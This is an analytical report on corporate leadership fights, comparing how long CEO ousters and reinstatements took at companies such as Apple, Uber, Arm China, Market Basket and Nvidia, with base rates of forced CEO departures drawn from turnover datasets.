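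Jobs stayed on as chairman but said he had no work to do. In September he told the directors that he was starting a new company, then revealed that he had recruited five Apple employees. He resigned on 17 September, 109 days after the reorganisation. Six days later Apple sued him, accusing him of breaching his duty and planning to use its confidential information. They settled on 17 January 1986, 231 days after the reorganisation (Pollack, 1986, *Steven Jobs Settles Suit Filed by Apple*). Jobs began his return in December 1996, when Apple agreed to buy the company he had left to start.

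### Fights that took months or years

Travis Kalanick's resignation from Uber was as abrupt as any of these exits, but the fight over his influence lasted much longer. Uber had faced months of scandal over sexual harassment and its methods of evading regulators. Arianna Huffington, a director, said in March 2017 that the board had full confidence in him. On 20 June five investment firms demanded in a letter that he leave, and he resigned that day. The firms held about 40 per cent of the votes, according to Inc42's *Uber Becomes Driverless, CEO Travis Kalanick Resigns Under Investor Pressure*.

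Kalanick kept his own board seat and the right to fill two more. One of the five firms, Benchmark, owned 13 per cent of Uber and believed he was using that position to get back in charge. It sued him on 10 August, alleging that he had tricked it into giving him power over the seats. Fortune's *Benchmark Ratchets Up Fight Against Uber Co-Founder Kalanick* (2017) reported that Benchmark also accused him of interfering in the search for his successor. The lawsuit has its own row in the table because it concerned control of the company.

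On 30 August a Delaware judge sent the case to private arbitration, a win for Kalanick (Korosec (2017), in *Lawsuit Against Ex-Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Heads to Arbitration*). The following month he filled both vacant seats without consulting the board.

SoftBank wanted to invest up to $10 billion in Uber, but the dispute was delaying the deal. On 12 November, 94 days after suing, Benchmark agreed to suspend the case, and Kalanick agreed to get the board's approval before replacing anyone in his two extra seats. The deal would also remove the super-voting shares that had given him and his allies extra power, according to Fortune's *Uber Board Strikes Agreement to Pave the Way for SoftBank Investment* (2017). SoftBank's purchase closed on 18 January 2018, and Benchmark dropped the suit a week later, 219 days after Kalanick resigned.

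The dispute at Arm China took far longer to settle, even though the board voted to remove the chief executive at the start. The company is a joint venture between the British chip designer Arm, which SoftBank owned, and Chinese investors. An investigation found that its chief executive, Allen Wu, had failed to disclose conflicts of interest. The board voted 7 to 1 to remove him on 4 June 2020, and the dispute was public by 11 June.

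Wu refused to leave. He held the company seal, a stamp that makes official documents valid in China, and was still registered as the company's legal representative. Caixin Global (2020) reported that he could use the seal to block any change to that registration. He kept running the company and tried to fire the replacements the board had appointed (PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage*).

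On 29 April 2022 Arm China's board unanimously appointed two co-chief executives. SoftBank's *Arm China Majority Shareholders Announce the Company's Corporate Governance Issue* states that the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of them, Liu Renchen, as legal representative, which was the important difference from 2020. The time to decision was 687 days.

Wu still refused to accept it, and ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed* described him holding out the following week. He had lost the official registration that had made his first refusal effective, though a stricter reading could date the decision later because he was still fighting. Full settlement came after 29 April, so it took more than 687 days.

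### The seven companies compared

The last column gives a second count that a reasonable forecaster might use.

| Case | First public act | Decision date | Days | Who prevailed | Date of full settlement | Alternative count in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Steve Jobs | 31 May 1985 | 31 May 1985 | 0 | Chief executive | 17 January 1986 (day 231) | 109, to Jobs's resignation as chairman |
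| Yahoo, Scott Thompson | 3 May 2012 | 13 May 2012 | 10 | Third Point | 16 May 2012 (day 13) | 248, from the start of Third Point's campaign |
| Uber, Travis Kalanick | 20 June 2017 | 20 June 2017 | 0 | Investors | 25 January 2018 (day 219) | 145, to the November truce |
| Uber, Benchmark's lawsuit | 10 August 2017 | 12 November 2017 | 94 | Mostly Benchmark | 25 January 2018 (day 168) | Included in the row above |
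| WeWork, Adam Neumann | 24 September 2019 | 24 September 2019 | 0 | Directors and SoftBank | 26 February 2021 (day 521) | About 42, from the attempt to go public |
| Twitter, Jack Dorsey | 9 March 2020 | 9 March 2020 | 0 | Chief executive | After 9 March 2020 | Under 14, from the first press reports |
| Arm China, Allen Wu | 11 June 2020 | 29 April 2022 | 687 | Board and shareholders | After 29 April 2022 (687+ days) | 694, from the board's vote |
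| Intel, Lip-Bu Tan | 7 August 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 4 | Chief executive | 11 August 2025 (day 4) | None |

### Why some fights end in days and others in years

Voting power is a poor predictor of how long these fights last. Neumann stepped down within days of the first reports even though he held a majority of the votes. Wu's opponents needed almost two years to remove him, despite having seven of the eight votes on the board.

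Neumann got a good price for giving up control, and selling was probably better for him than using his voting majority to keep his job. WeWork had never made a profit and had just failed to raise money from the public, so it needed SoftBank. If he had stayed, he might have ended up running a company without the money to continue, and his own shares would have lost much of their value.

Money also helps explain the truce at Uber. Benchmark and Kalanick both owned shares in Uber, which was about to receive a large investment, so both had a reason to compromise before the deal could collapse. Benchmark's stake was worth nearly $9 billion, and the deal would let it sell some of that. A deadline speeds up a settlement only if the person refusing to move will lose something by missing it. SoftBank also wanted the Arm China dispute finished, because it was delaying a plan to list Arm on the stock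 market, but the delay put pressure on the owners and not on Wu.

Most of these fights ended quickly even though none was decided by a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023, so a quick decision doesn't require one.

Apple's case shows that a small staff revolt may not be enough to change a board's decision. Uttal found that employees loyal to Jobs were threatening to resign, but the directors did not back down. Apple was about to cut 1,200 jobs, so its directors probably feared losing some of Jobs's supporters much less than OpenAI's board feared losing almost all its staff. Customers don't seem to have decided any of the seven fights.

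Control of legal documents has the clearest effect on how long a dispute lasts, although Arm China is the only example. In the American cases, the leader's formal authority ended when the resignation or reorganisation took effect. At Arm China, the board's decision had little practical effect until the official registration changed. Until then, Wu could still sign for the company, and the dispute made it hard for Arm even to carry out audits, according to ITPro's *Arm finally ousts China CEO to clear way for IPO*. If a dismissed leader still holds a subsidiary's seal, registration or bank accounts, the dispute will probably last months at least, however lopsided the board's vote.

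Lawsuits greatly delayed full settlement but mostly did not affect who led the company. At Apple and WeWork, the leader had already lost power when the suits began, and the suits were about trade secrets and money. Benchmark's suit was about control, but the parties settled it through the SoftBank deal without a ruling on its merits.

The WeWork lawsuit moved slowly. SoftBank was accused in April 2020 of breaking its promise, and in December the court was still deciding which of two rival board committees controlled the case. Morris James' *Chancery Resolves Dispute Between Competing Special Committees* explains that the second committee wanted to drop the case and the judge would not let it. None of the seven fights required a judge to decide who was chief executive, so they don't show how long that would take.

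Whether a leader's exit ends the dispute depends more on the exit agreement than on the amount of ill feeling. Yahoo, Thompson and Third Point gave up most of their claims when Thompson left, and the dispute was over three days later. Neumann's agreement depended on a share purchase that had not yet happened, and when SoftBank backed out, a new dispute began. Kalanick left Uber without settling who would control his board seats, and Jobs stayed at Apple as chairman while planning another company. It is therefore worth checking what an ousted leader still owns, controls or expects to receive before predicting that a quick exit will end the dispute.

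### Leaders who survive and leave later

Dorsey kept his job in March 2020, but *The New York Times*, in a story that Firstpost carried, described the deal as keeping him in charge "at least for now". He resigned in November 2021, about 20 months after the truce.

Dorsey was still chief executive in March 2021 but had left by March 2022, so a forecasting question asked in March 2020 about whether he would keep the job would have had a different answer over one year than over two. His exit after 20 months does not by itself show that Elliott forced him out, because chief executives leave for many reasons and several could have arisen in that time. But Elliott had wanted him gone and now had one of its own people on the board, so the challenge had at least made him easier to replace.

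Wu stayed in charge even longer after the board first voted against him, and with less support. He lasted because the directors could not enforce their decision, whereas Dorsey had reached an agreement with his opponents. Both would count as "still in charge" after a year, so whether a leader keeps the job is a poor measure of whether the dispute is over.

In August 2025, Trump withdrew his demand that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Intel had not replaced any directors, so the settlement depended on Trump's continued approval. Jensen Huang's position at Nvidia also depends on Trump's approval.

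### The typical length, and how much it depends on the cases

The eight fights, counting Uber's two separately, took a median of 2 days to reach a decision. The median is that low because four of them ended on the day they officially began. The other four took 4, 10, 94 and 687 days, with a median of 52.

Two of the four fights ended within two weeks, one took about three months and one took almost two years. These durations are more informative than the median of 52 days, since no fight lasted close to that long. The median also depends heavily on which companies are included. It would be 10 days without Arm China and 94 without Intel.

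The results depend as much on when each count starts and ends as on which companies are included. The alternative counts in the table, with Uber counted once and Intel left at 4 days, have a median of 109 days. Yahoo's 248 days, for example, cover Third Point's whole campaign for change, while the 10-day count covers only the fight over Thompson. A forecaster should choose the kind of count that fits the question's wording, because mixing the two could produce almost any answer.

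Full settlement typically took much longer. Counting Uber once, the median across the seven companies was 219 to 231 days, depending on when Twitter finished the work it had agreed to do. Settlement times ranged from 4 days at Intel to more than 687 at Arm China. Leaving out a single company could move the median to as low as about 116 days or as high as about 376.

These figures also come from fights that people still remember, which favors long or dramatic ones. A quiet dispute that ended after a week of private talks would probably not be on the list. The medians are therefore not base rates, but the gap between them is informative. At Apple, Uber and WeWork, the leader lost the job or the operating role immediately, and the legal consequences then lasted at least seven months.

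## What happened to leaders who were removed and then reinstated

None of those seven companies took back a leader it had just pushed out. Quick reversals like Altman's and Huang's are rare. The closest well-documented precedents are Teresa Sullivan at the University of Virginia, Arthur T. Demoulas at the supermarket chain Market Basket and Steve Appleton at the memory-chip maker Micron. Each lost the top post under pressure and got it back within ten weeks, and all three were still in charge five years later. But Demoulas lost the job again in 2025, over much the same complaint as the first time.

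### University of Virginia, 2012

The property developer Helen Dragas was rector, the head of the university's governing Board of Visitors. On Friday 8 June 2012, she and the vice rector, Mark Kington, told Sullivan that they were dissatisfied with her performance and had the votes to remove her. UVA Magazine's *Timeline* (2012) records that they gave her 24 hours to sign a separation agreement. They announced her resignation on Sunday 10 June, less than two years after she started. Dragas said the university needed a bolder leader with a concrete strategic plan, but gave few details.

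The Faculty Senate, the professors' elected body, declared no confidence in the board on 14 June. On 18 June more than 2,000 people rallied outside while the board spent nearly 12 hours choosing an interim president. Kington resigned the next day. On 22 June the board's choice, a dean named Carl Zeithaml, suspended talks about taking the job because of the support for Sullivan. The same day Governor Bob McDonnell told the board to take final action by Tuesday 26 June or he would ask all its members to resign. That Tuesday the board voted 15–0 to reinstate Sullivan.

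The time to decision was 16 days. *At U-Va., tensions persist between Sullivan and Dragas* (Johnson, 2013) gives 18 days of upheaval, which is the count from the private meeting on 8 June.

McDonnell demanded a decision but said he would not dictate what it should be, while Trump, in a seemingly similar intervention at Nvidia, wanted a particular man back. Constantz reports in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback compares to return of Jobs, Altman* that Michael Useem, a management professor at Wharton, could not think of another case in which a US president or administration had asked for a particular person to run a company.

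Right after reinstating Sullivan, the board also voted unanimously to support Dragas, and McDonnell reappointed Dragas to the board that summer. Sullivan therefore went back to work under the person who had removed her, as Huang has done.

The first five months after Sullivan's reinstatement on 26 June were fairly quiet, and in November the board extended her contract by a year, with a list of goals and quarterly evaluations. In December, the university's accrediting agency put the university on warning. University of Virginia's *SACS Issues Warning to University* explains that the agency faulted the board's governance and the faculty's role in governance, after a review linked to Sullivan's resignation and return. This counts as renewed strain, about 170 days after her reinstatement. If the agency opened its review before 26 June, a stricter reader would treat the warning as part of the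 original dispute.

In February 2013, Dragas returned Sullivan's draft of her own goals for the year with a list of 65, 22 of which nobody had mentioned before. Sullivan emailed the whole board to object to "micromanagement" and wrote that she did not "care to be set up to fail". The Cavalier Daily (2013) reported that after *The Washington Post* published the exchange, the Faculty Senate said it was disheartened, and Dragas criticised the senators for reacting to a newspaper story.

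This quarrel doesn't fit any of the three grades of recurrence, because nobody left, sued or opened an inquiry over it, and Dragas did not openly ask for Sullivan's removal. But it is more useful to a forecaster than the accreditor's warning, because the same two people were again fighting over who set the university's priorities. The board shortened the list that month and backed Sullivan's main aim, higher pay for the faculty.

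Outside bodies took longer to finish their reviews. The American Association of University Professors published its investigation, *College and University Governance* (2013), in March 2013. The accreditor lifted its warning on 10 December 2013, according to the University of Virginia's *Agency Moves U.Va. Back to Unblemished Accreditation* (2013), so full settlement took 548 days. Sullivan announced her retirement in January 2017 and left in July 2018, six years after her reinstatement.

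### Market Basket, 2014 and again in 2025

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, and Arthur T. Demoulas had run it since 2008. He was good at the job and disliked supervision. He told the directors in 2012, "There's only one boss in the company." *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware judge's ruling on his second dismissal, is the best account of what followed and also covers the first.

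In June 2014 a relative switched sides and gave the rival branch a majority of the shares. That branch replaced two directors, and on 23 June the new board fired Demoulas for failing to give it information, appear before it or meet its members.

Employees walked out, customers stayed away and many suppliers refused to fill orders. Managers at 68 of the 71 stores prepared to resign. The chain lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy, yet the other side held out until 27 August, 65 days after the firing. OpenAI's board gave way to a staff revolt in four days. It probably gave way sooner because its directors had no shares to sell, while Demoulas's opponents owned half the company and would leave only if somebody paid them. He and his three sisters bought them out for $1.6 billion, all of it borrowed. The sale closed on 12 December, 172 days after the firing.

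Demoulas says he had nothing to do with the walkout. Laster did not believe him, and noted that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side fired him.

The deal removed all of his opponents from the company but didn't address their complaint, and he went back to running the chain as before. The sisters who had helped him return now together held about 60 per cent of the shares and felt shut out. In February 2019 they put an independent director on the board over his objection. One sister, Glorianne, wrote to him that she was wholly behind him but that "support doesn't mean Blind Compliance". A year later she asked for small things, such as invitations to retirement ceremonies and news of new stores, and he ignored the requests. The sisters added a second independent director and then a third, which gave independent directors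 three of the five seats.

In spring 2025 these directors heard rumours that Demoulas's lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They feared he would "run the same play", according to a passage from the ruling quoted in CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* (2026). So they formed a committee that excluded his remaining ally on the board, suspended him and his closest managers in May, and hired a law firm to investigate.

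After mediation failed, Market Basket's board fired Artie T. Demoulas in September 2025 and named the chief financial officer as his interim replacement, according to Concord Monitor's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026). The judge, Laster, upheld both decisions on 20 April 2026. He accepted that Demoulas had run the business profitably and that the board had not fired him over its results.

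The revolt that got Demoulas reinstated in 2014 contributed to his removal in 2025, because the next board learned from it what to prepare for. OpenAI's and Nvidia's directors have learned the same thing.

Demoulas's second exit came 11 years after his return, much longer than the periods forecasting questions usually cover. The first visible sign of trouble came within five years, when the sisters used their votes to appoint a director he opposed. That doesn't count as strain under the definition used here, but similar appointments are worth watching for at other companies.

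### Micron, 1996

Appleton's case looks the most like Huang's, because he led a chip company, resigned under pressure and returned in about a week. It is also the worst documented. He resigned on a Thursday in January 1996, apparently at the wish of J.R. Simplot, a potato magnate who owned 20 per cent of Micron, according to Associated Press' *Micron Expansion On Track*. The company had already named Tyler Lowrey as its new chief executive.

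InformationWeek's *Steve Appleton, Survivor* gives a different account, in which Joe Parkinson, a former chief executive who was still on the board, wanted his old power back. The board sided with Parkinson and offered Appleton a lesser job. Appleton quit, and within days the directors asked him to return. The InformationWeek writer had left Micron in 1985, so the *Associated Press* report, published the day after the resignation, is better evidence for Simplot's role. Both accounts can be true if Simplot was backing Parkinson. The only precise figure for Appleton's absence, eight days, comes from WordDisk's *Steve Appleton*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, but it is consistent with InformationWeek's "a few days".

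InformationWeek describes his hold on the company after that as "unquestioned." He was still running it 16 years later, when he died in a plane crash in February 2012, and Fortune (2017) confirms that his successor took over that year. It is unknown whether anyone resigned or sued in the months after his return.

### Founders who lost the job again sooner

Four other founders probably belong in the same class, but the main count excludes them because their dates below are approximate and unverified. Including them makes reinstatement look much less secure.

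Wu Changjiang founded NVC Lighting, a Chinese lamp maker. His co-founders pushed him out in 2005, but the company's dealers got him back within days. He left the top post again in May 2012 during a fight with investors. Workers went on strike, dealers stopped ordering, and by January 2013 he was chief executive again. The board removed him for good about 19 months later, in August 2014. By then his opponent was Wang Donglei, whose company had bought into NVC as Wu's ally, so Wu, like Demoulas, was removed by people who had first joined him as partners.

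IAC, the parent company of the dating app Tinder, replaced Sean Rad as Tinder's chief executive in March 2015 and reinstated him that August, when his successor left. Rad stayed in the job for about 16 months, then became chairman in December 2016. It is unclear whether IAC forced the move.

In October 2019, Micree Zhan's co-founder forced him out of Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin mining machines. They fought in court and over the company's registration until January 2021, when the co-founder resigned and Zhan took back control. He is not known to have lost it since.

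The dispute that returned fastest was at Housing.com, an Indian property site. Its chief executive, Rahul Yadav, resigned in a quarrel with investors in spring 2015 and withdrew the resignation within days. The board fired him about two months later. Yadav may have quit more in anger than under pressure, so his resignation is a borderline case of removal.

Tata Sons, the holding company of India's Tata group, removed Cyrus Mistry as chairman in October 2016. A tribunal ordered his return in December 2019, but the Supreme Court suspended the order within weeks and overturned it in 2021. Mistry never resumed the post, so he does not count as reinstated, and the order came after the 24-month limit anyway. A bet on whether he would "be reinstated" might still have paid out on the day of the tribunal's order. A good question would require him to have actually resumed the post.

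### How often trouble came back

Each table cell gives the most serious recurrence the leader had faced by that point, with time counted from the day the return was announced. Huang's row runs to 4 December 2026 and Altman's to 1 December.

| Leader | Out and back | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Appleton, Micron | January 1996 (8 days) | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
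| Teresa Sullivan, University of Virginia | 10–26 June 2012 (16 days) | None | None | Strain | Strain | Strain |
| Arthur T. Demoulas, Market Basket | 23 June–27 August 2014 (65 days) | None | None | None | None | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 17–21 November 2023 (4 days) | None | None | Strain | Strain | Strain so far |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 12–23 November 2026 (11 days) | Strain so far | Strain so far | Strain so far | Strain so far | Strain so far |
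| **Renewed strain** | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| **Renewed challenge** | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| **Second exit** | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

The totals include a leader only once the whole period has passed since their return. Otherwise, Huang's strain would count immediately while a leader with a calm first fortnight could not count at all, and the rate would be too high. The figure for strain drops to 1 of 3 at five years because Altman has not been back that long.

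Strain was common within six months, appearing in 2 of 4 cases, or 2 of 3 without Appleton, whose early months are poorly documented. None of these cases shows a second exit, but with so few of them, that is weak evidence that reinstated leaders are secure. If 30 per cent of reinstated leaders were forced out again within a year, there would still be about a one in four chance that all of a group of four would last the year. If half were forced out within five years, there would be a one in eight chance that all of a group of three would last that long.

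The choice of cases matters even more. Adding the most recent returns of Wu, Rad, Zhan and Yadav raises the count of second exits from 0 of 4 to 1 of 8 within a year, and from 0 of 3 to 3 of 7 within five years. The five-year count would be 2 of 7 if Rad's ambiguous move were not treated as an exit. These additions probably push the rate too high, since Wu and Yadav are well known partly because they lost their positions twice. A chief executive who returned and then ran an unremarkable company for ten years would be much harder to find.

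Of the five precedents Constantz picked after Huang's return, only Altman's meets the 24-month rule. WCPO's *Jensen Huang was quickly reinstated at Nvidia* (2026) covers five chief executives besides Huang who had lost their jobs, and again only Altman had been reinstated. Press lists repeat the famous cases, so a proper sample would require searching company filings for reversed departures.

### Opponents who stayed and complaints left open

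A returning leader might seem safer if the people behind the removal have gone, and safer still if somebody has dealt with their complaint.

| Leader | Opponents after the return | Original complaint | First recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appleton | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Sullivan | Rector stayed, vice rector left | Left open | Strain, about day 170 |
| Demoulas | Left, after selling their shares | Left open | Challenge, after almost 11 years |
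| Altman | Three of four left the board | Reviewed, still disputed | Strain, day 100 |
| Huang | Stayed | Left open | Strain, day 10 |

The dates only weakly support the first idea. Demoulas had the cleanest break with his opponents and the longest peace afterward, while Huang, who had no such break, had almost none. But Altman, whose opponents mostly left, faced strain sooner than Sullivan, whose main opponent stayed. With only two cases of each kind, any pattern in the timing would mean little.

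The more informative difference between the two cases is who caused the trouble. Sullivan's hardest quarrel after her return was with Dragas, who still helped set her goals and judge her work. Altman's strain came from Musk, an outsider, and from Sutskever, who had lost his board seat and could only leave. Opponents removed from the board can still sue, resign or testify, but they can no longer vote on whether the leader keeps the job. Removing them should therefore reduce renewed challenges and second exits more than strain.

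The effect wears off as new people gain power. At Market Basket, the sisters removed the chief executive about a decade after their cousins had first removed him in 2014. At NVC, the second removal came less than two years after the reinstatement.

None of these returns clearly settled the complaint against the leader, so settled complaints can't be compared with open ones. Altman's came closest, because a law firm examined his firing and found that his conduct had not required it, but former directors and executives repeated the charges under oath in 2026.

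Quick reinstatements may be inherently bad at settling complaints. The people who campaign for them usually regard the removal itself as the problem. When Huang returned, Musk wrote that "the mistake has been corrected", according to The Korea Times' *A handshake with Jensen* (2026). On that view, nothing else needs fixing once the leader is back. A board under pressure from such a campaign has to decide within days whether to reverse itself, but finding out whether its original worry was justified takes weeks or months.

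Market Basket is the clearest example of an unresolved complaint returning after a leader is reinstated. Demoulas's cousins said in 2014 that he would not answer to the board, and directors backed by his sisters said the same in 2025. At the University of Virginia, Dragas complained in June 2012 that Sullivan lacked a concrete plan, and by February 2013 Dragas was sending Sullivan a plan with 65 parts.

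Huang has both disadvantages. Harvey Jones, who had told staff about Huang's "lack of candour", remains chair. In his memo to staff on the day Huang returned, reprinted in Mint's *We will continue to grow*, Jones did not mention candour and said only that the board had acted "after careful consideration". The board did say publicly that Huang had satisfied it on that point. Huang told employees he would be "a better CEO the second time around", conceding that something was wrong the first time.

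Sullivan's case is the closest to Huang's, because she also returned under the person who had removed her, Dragas, and she lasted six years. This is only limited reassurance for Huang. The case against Sullivan was about strategy, and no investigator was going to discover anything worse, so Dragas never had a new reason to act. Huang's directors are still waiting for a report on his conduct, and an unfavourable one would give them such a reason.

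### Why Steve Jobs is a poor comparison

The comebacks people remember best took years. Steve Jobs became Apple's interim chief executive in 1997, 12 years after losing his fight with John Sculley, and he had never held that post before. By then Apple was losing market share and needed rescuing, and Sculley no longer ran it. The directors could judge whether Jobs could save the company without deciding whether the 1985 board had been right about him or asking him to work with the people who had beaten him.

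Michigan Public quoted Kalin Kolev of Marquette University, who has studied returning chief executives, as saying that nothing significant had changed during Altman's few days away. But his co-author Chris Bingham, of the University of North Carolina, warned that the chaos of those days would probably have a lasting effect. Their research on how companies perform under returning leaders mostly concerns longer absences, so it is of little help in predicting whether last month's dispute will resume.

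Other famous returns don't qualify because nobody had forced the leader out. Michael Dell had stayed on as chairman while somebody else ran his company. In 2020, Bob Iger handed Disney to a successor he had chosen, and he returned in 2022, according to Business Standard's *Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (2026).

Twitter forced out Jack Dorsey in 2008 over his management. He later returned, and Elliott Management challenged him in 2020. But Elliott had different complaints, so counting its campaign as a recurrence of the 2008 dispute would be misleading.

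## How often chief executives are forced out or brought back

Working out how often chief executives lose their jobs takes a count of every departure at a fixed list of companies. Famous reinstatements can't show the rate, because hardly anyone writes about the chief executives who kept their jobs. The best counts cover companies listed on American stock markets, so some of their figures apply to AI labs much better than others.

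### The ordinary yearly and quarterly rate

Between January 2017 and December 2025, exechange recorded 2,705 chief executive departures from companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest companies listed in the United States. The count leaves out interim leaders and exits that followed mergers, takeovers or spin-offs. About a third of the departures were forced. The yearly share ranged from 18.7 per cent in 2017 to 41.6 per cent in 2024, and was 39.8 per cent in 2025. exechange links the recent highs partly to boards wanting leaders who are ready for AI, though a count of departures can't show why boards acted.

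These figures are shares of departures, whereas a forecaster usually needs the hazard for a chief executive who is still in the job.

The 2,705 departures over nine years come to about 300 a year, or 10 per cent of 3,000 companies. A third of the departures, about 99 a year, were forced. That is 3.3 per cent of companies, so 96.7 per cent of chief executives avoid a forced exit in a given year. If the risk is the same in every quarter, 99.16 per cent avoid one each quarter, because 0.9916 to the fourth power is 0.967. The quarterly risk is therefore about 0.8 per cent, or 1 in 120.

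The lowest and highest years give a sense of the range. exechange counted 48 forced exits in 2017 and 134 in 2024.

| Period | All departures, per year | Forced exits, per year | Forced exits, per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (lowest) | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 2017–2025 (average) | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 2024 (highest) | 10.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Other counts of total turnover are close to this. The Conference Board, a business research group, put it at 11 per cent for the Russell 3000 in 2025 and projected 13 per cent for the S&P 500, an index of large companies. Multiplying the 11 per cent by exechange's forced share for 2025 gives a forced-exit rate of about 4.4 per cent. Turnover may have eased since then. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* counted 30 departures at S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026, down from 36 a year earlier. Across all the countries it tracks,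 the total was the lowest for any first half in nine years.

In 2025, chief executive turnover in the S&P 500 was only slightly higher among the quarter of companies with the worst shareholder returns (14 per cent) than among the rest (12 per cent), according to The Conference Board. These figures include planned retirements, which are common at successful companies, so the gap in forced exits could be much wider.

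The average hazard also covers chief executives at very different levels of risk. In a given quarter, most face no challenge and a few are in serious trouble. A leader whose board is already investigating him is one of those few, so for someone in Huang's position, 0.8 per cent is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

### A second count

Gentry and colleagues' database covers the S&P 1500 from 2000 to 2018, which leaves out the smaller companies in the Russell 3000. Of its 4,141 departures, 2,193 were retirements, 870 were dismissals for poor performance and 153 were dismissals over personal conduct. Another 117 were deaths or illnesses, and 117 were moves to new ventures or employers. The remaining 691 either had too little information or belonged to a category for interim leaders, mergers and the like. Excluding those 691 makes the count roughly comparable with exechange's,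 and dismissals then make up 30 per cent of departures.

Dividing the 1,023 dismissals by 19 years and 1,500 companies gives 3.6 per cent a year. This is probably a little too high, because the database still includes some companies that have left the index. The database averages about 182 comparable departures a year, but Spencer Stuart, an executive search firm, counted 168 new chief executives in the S&P 1500 in 2025, which it called the most in more than 15 years. The true rate is therefore probably close to exechange's 3.3 per cent.

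That agreement is partly luck. Both sources cover 2017 and 2018. Their shares of forced exits are almost the same for 2018, at about 37 per cent, but for 2017 the share is 31 per cent in Gentry and colleagues' data and 18.7 per cent in exechange's. The two sources cover different companies, but a gap that large in a single year probably also reflects different definitions of "forced".

### How researchers decide that an exit was forced

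exechange gives a departure one point for each of nine warning signs:

- oddities in the form of the announcement
- oddities in its wording
- an unusual age for leaving
- short notice
- a short time in the job
- a weak share price
- an unclear reason
- difficult circumstances
- problems with the succession

An openly forced exit gets 10 points.

Laxman Narasimhan's exit from Starbucks in August 2024 scored 9, one point above the cutoff for a forced exit. He was 57 and left immediately after 17 months in the job, and the company gave no explicit reason. In a regulatory filing the next day, Starbucks stated that his departure was unrelated to any disagreement, but it also called the exit a termination "without cause", meaning the company had ended his employment. A researcher who relied only on the statement about disagreements could easily have classed the exit as voluntary.

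This method can give a high score to someone who freely chose to leave a struggling company, because it counts a falling share price and difficult circumstances, which are reasons a board might fire somebody but not evidence that it did. It can also miss real dismissals. Huang was 63, close to the average retirement age of 62, and had run Nvidia for 33 years, so he would probably miss two of the nine points. His score would then be at most 7, below the cutoff, unless exechange treated his resignation as openly forced.

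Gentry and colleagues made the opposite assumption, treating an exit as voluntary unless their coders found enough evidence that it wasn't. An automated search found 28,424 news articles, of which 5,242 were relevant. When another person recoded 200 of the departures, the results matched the original coding 87 per cent of the time.

The Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019) counts an exit as a dismissal only if the chief executive is under 64. By that rule, 12 S&P 500 companies (2.4 per cent) dismissed their chief executives in 2018, which the Conference Board described as a level not seen in almost two decades. Because methods differ and the rate varies from year to year, a range of 2 to 5 per cent a year describes the ordinary rate better than an exact figure of 3.3 per cent.

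Dismissals over personal conduct are much rarer, and their measured rate depends even more on definitions. exechange recorded 44 departures linked to alleged misconduct in nine years, about one a year for every 600 companies. Seven involved relationships with employees. The 44 departures made up about 5 per cent of exechange's forced exits, but personal conduct accounted for 15 per cent of the dismissals in Gentry and colleagues' database, which defines it more broadly to include breaches of company policy and criminal charges.

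The rate can also change quickly when boards become less tolerant. The Conference Board found one departure over personal conduct in the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2017 and five in 2018, during the #MeToo campaign against sexual misconduct. The long-run average is therefore a poor guide to how a board would treat an affair with an employee today.

### Founders of start-ups

Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to replace the founders, and may use it even when the business is growing.

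Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied 11,929 venture-backed American companies founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15 per cent had replaced at least one founder. Almost 40 per cent of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role.

In Harvard Business Review's *What Happens to a Startup When Venture Capitalists Replace the Founder*, the researchers assumed that a founder had been replaced when a new executive took the founder's old title. This includes founders who were never chief executive and founders who willingly gave up their roles. For example, Barret Zoph would count as replaced if Thinking Machines Lab hired another chief technology officer, even though Mira Murati remained in charge.

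The 15 per cent is also a total over each company's life, not a yearly rate. If the researchers followed the average company for five years, the yearly rate would be about 3 per cent. Over ten years, it would be about 1.6 per cent. Both figures include voluntary changes, so the rate of forced exits among founders would be lower.

Companies that replaced a founder did worse than those that didn't, but this may be because investors stepped in at companies that were already failing. To separate the effect of replacing a founder from the effect of already failing, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from moving to a rival employer. Where states made these agreements harder to enforce, experienced managers were easier to hire and founders were more likely to be replaced, for reasons unrelated to how any one company was doing. Replacements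 that happened for this reason made a stock-market listing or an attractive sale more likely, and the benefit seemed larger when the old founder left altogether.

Timing is the more useful question for a forecaster. Noam Wasserman suggested in 2003 that investors may replace the founder of a fast-growing company because they doubt the founder can run a larger one. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* summarises earlier research on fast-growing companies, which likewise found that founders were most at risk of being replaced after rapid expansion or an important milestone.

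Chen and co-authors (2021) studied 4,172 Danish start-ups, few of which had venture capital. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. As the researchers expected, replacement was most common at the worst and best performers, so a lab's success does not make its founder safe, especially around a large funding round or a stock-market listing.

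### Leaders who come back

*Boomerang CEOs*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the largest study of returning chief executives. The researchers compared 167 who returned to S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017 with more than 6,000 other chief executives. Returns averaged between six and seven a year across the index, and those who returned made up less than 3 per cent of the chief executives in the study.

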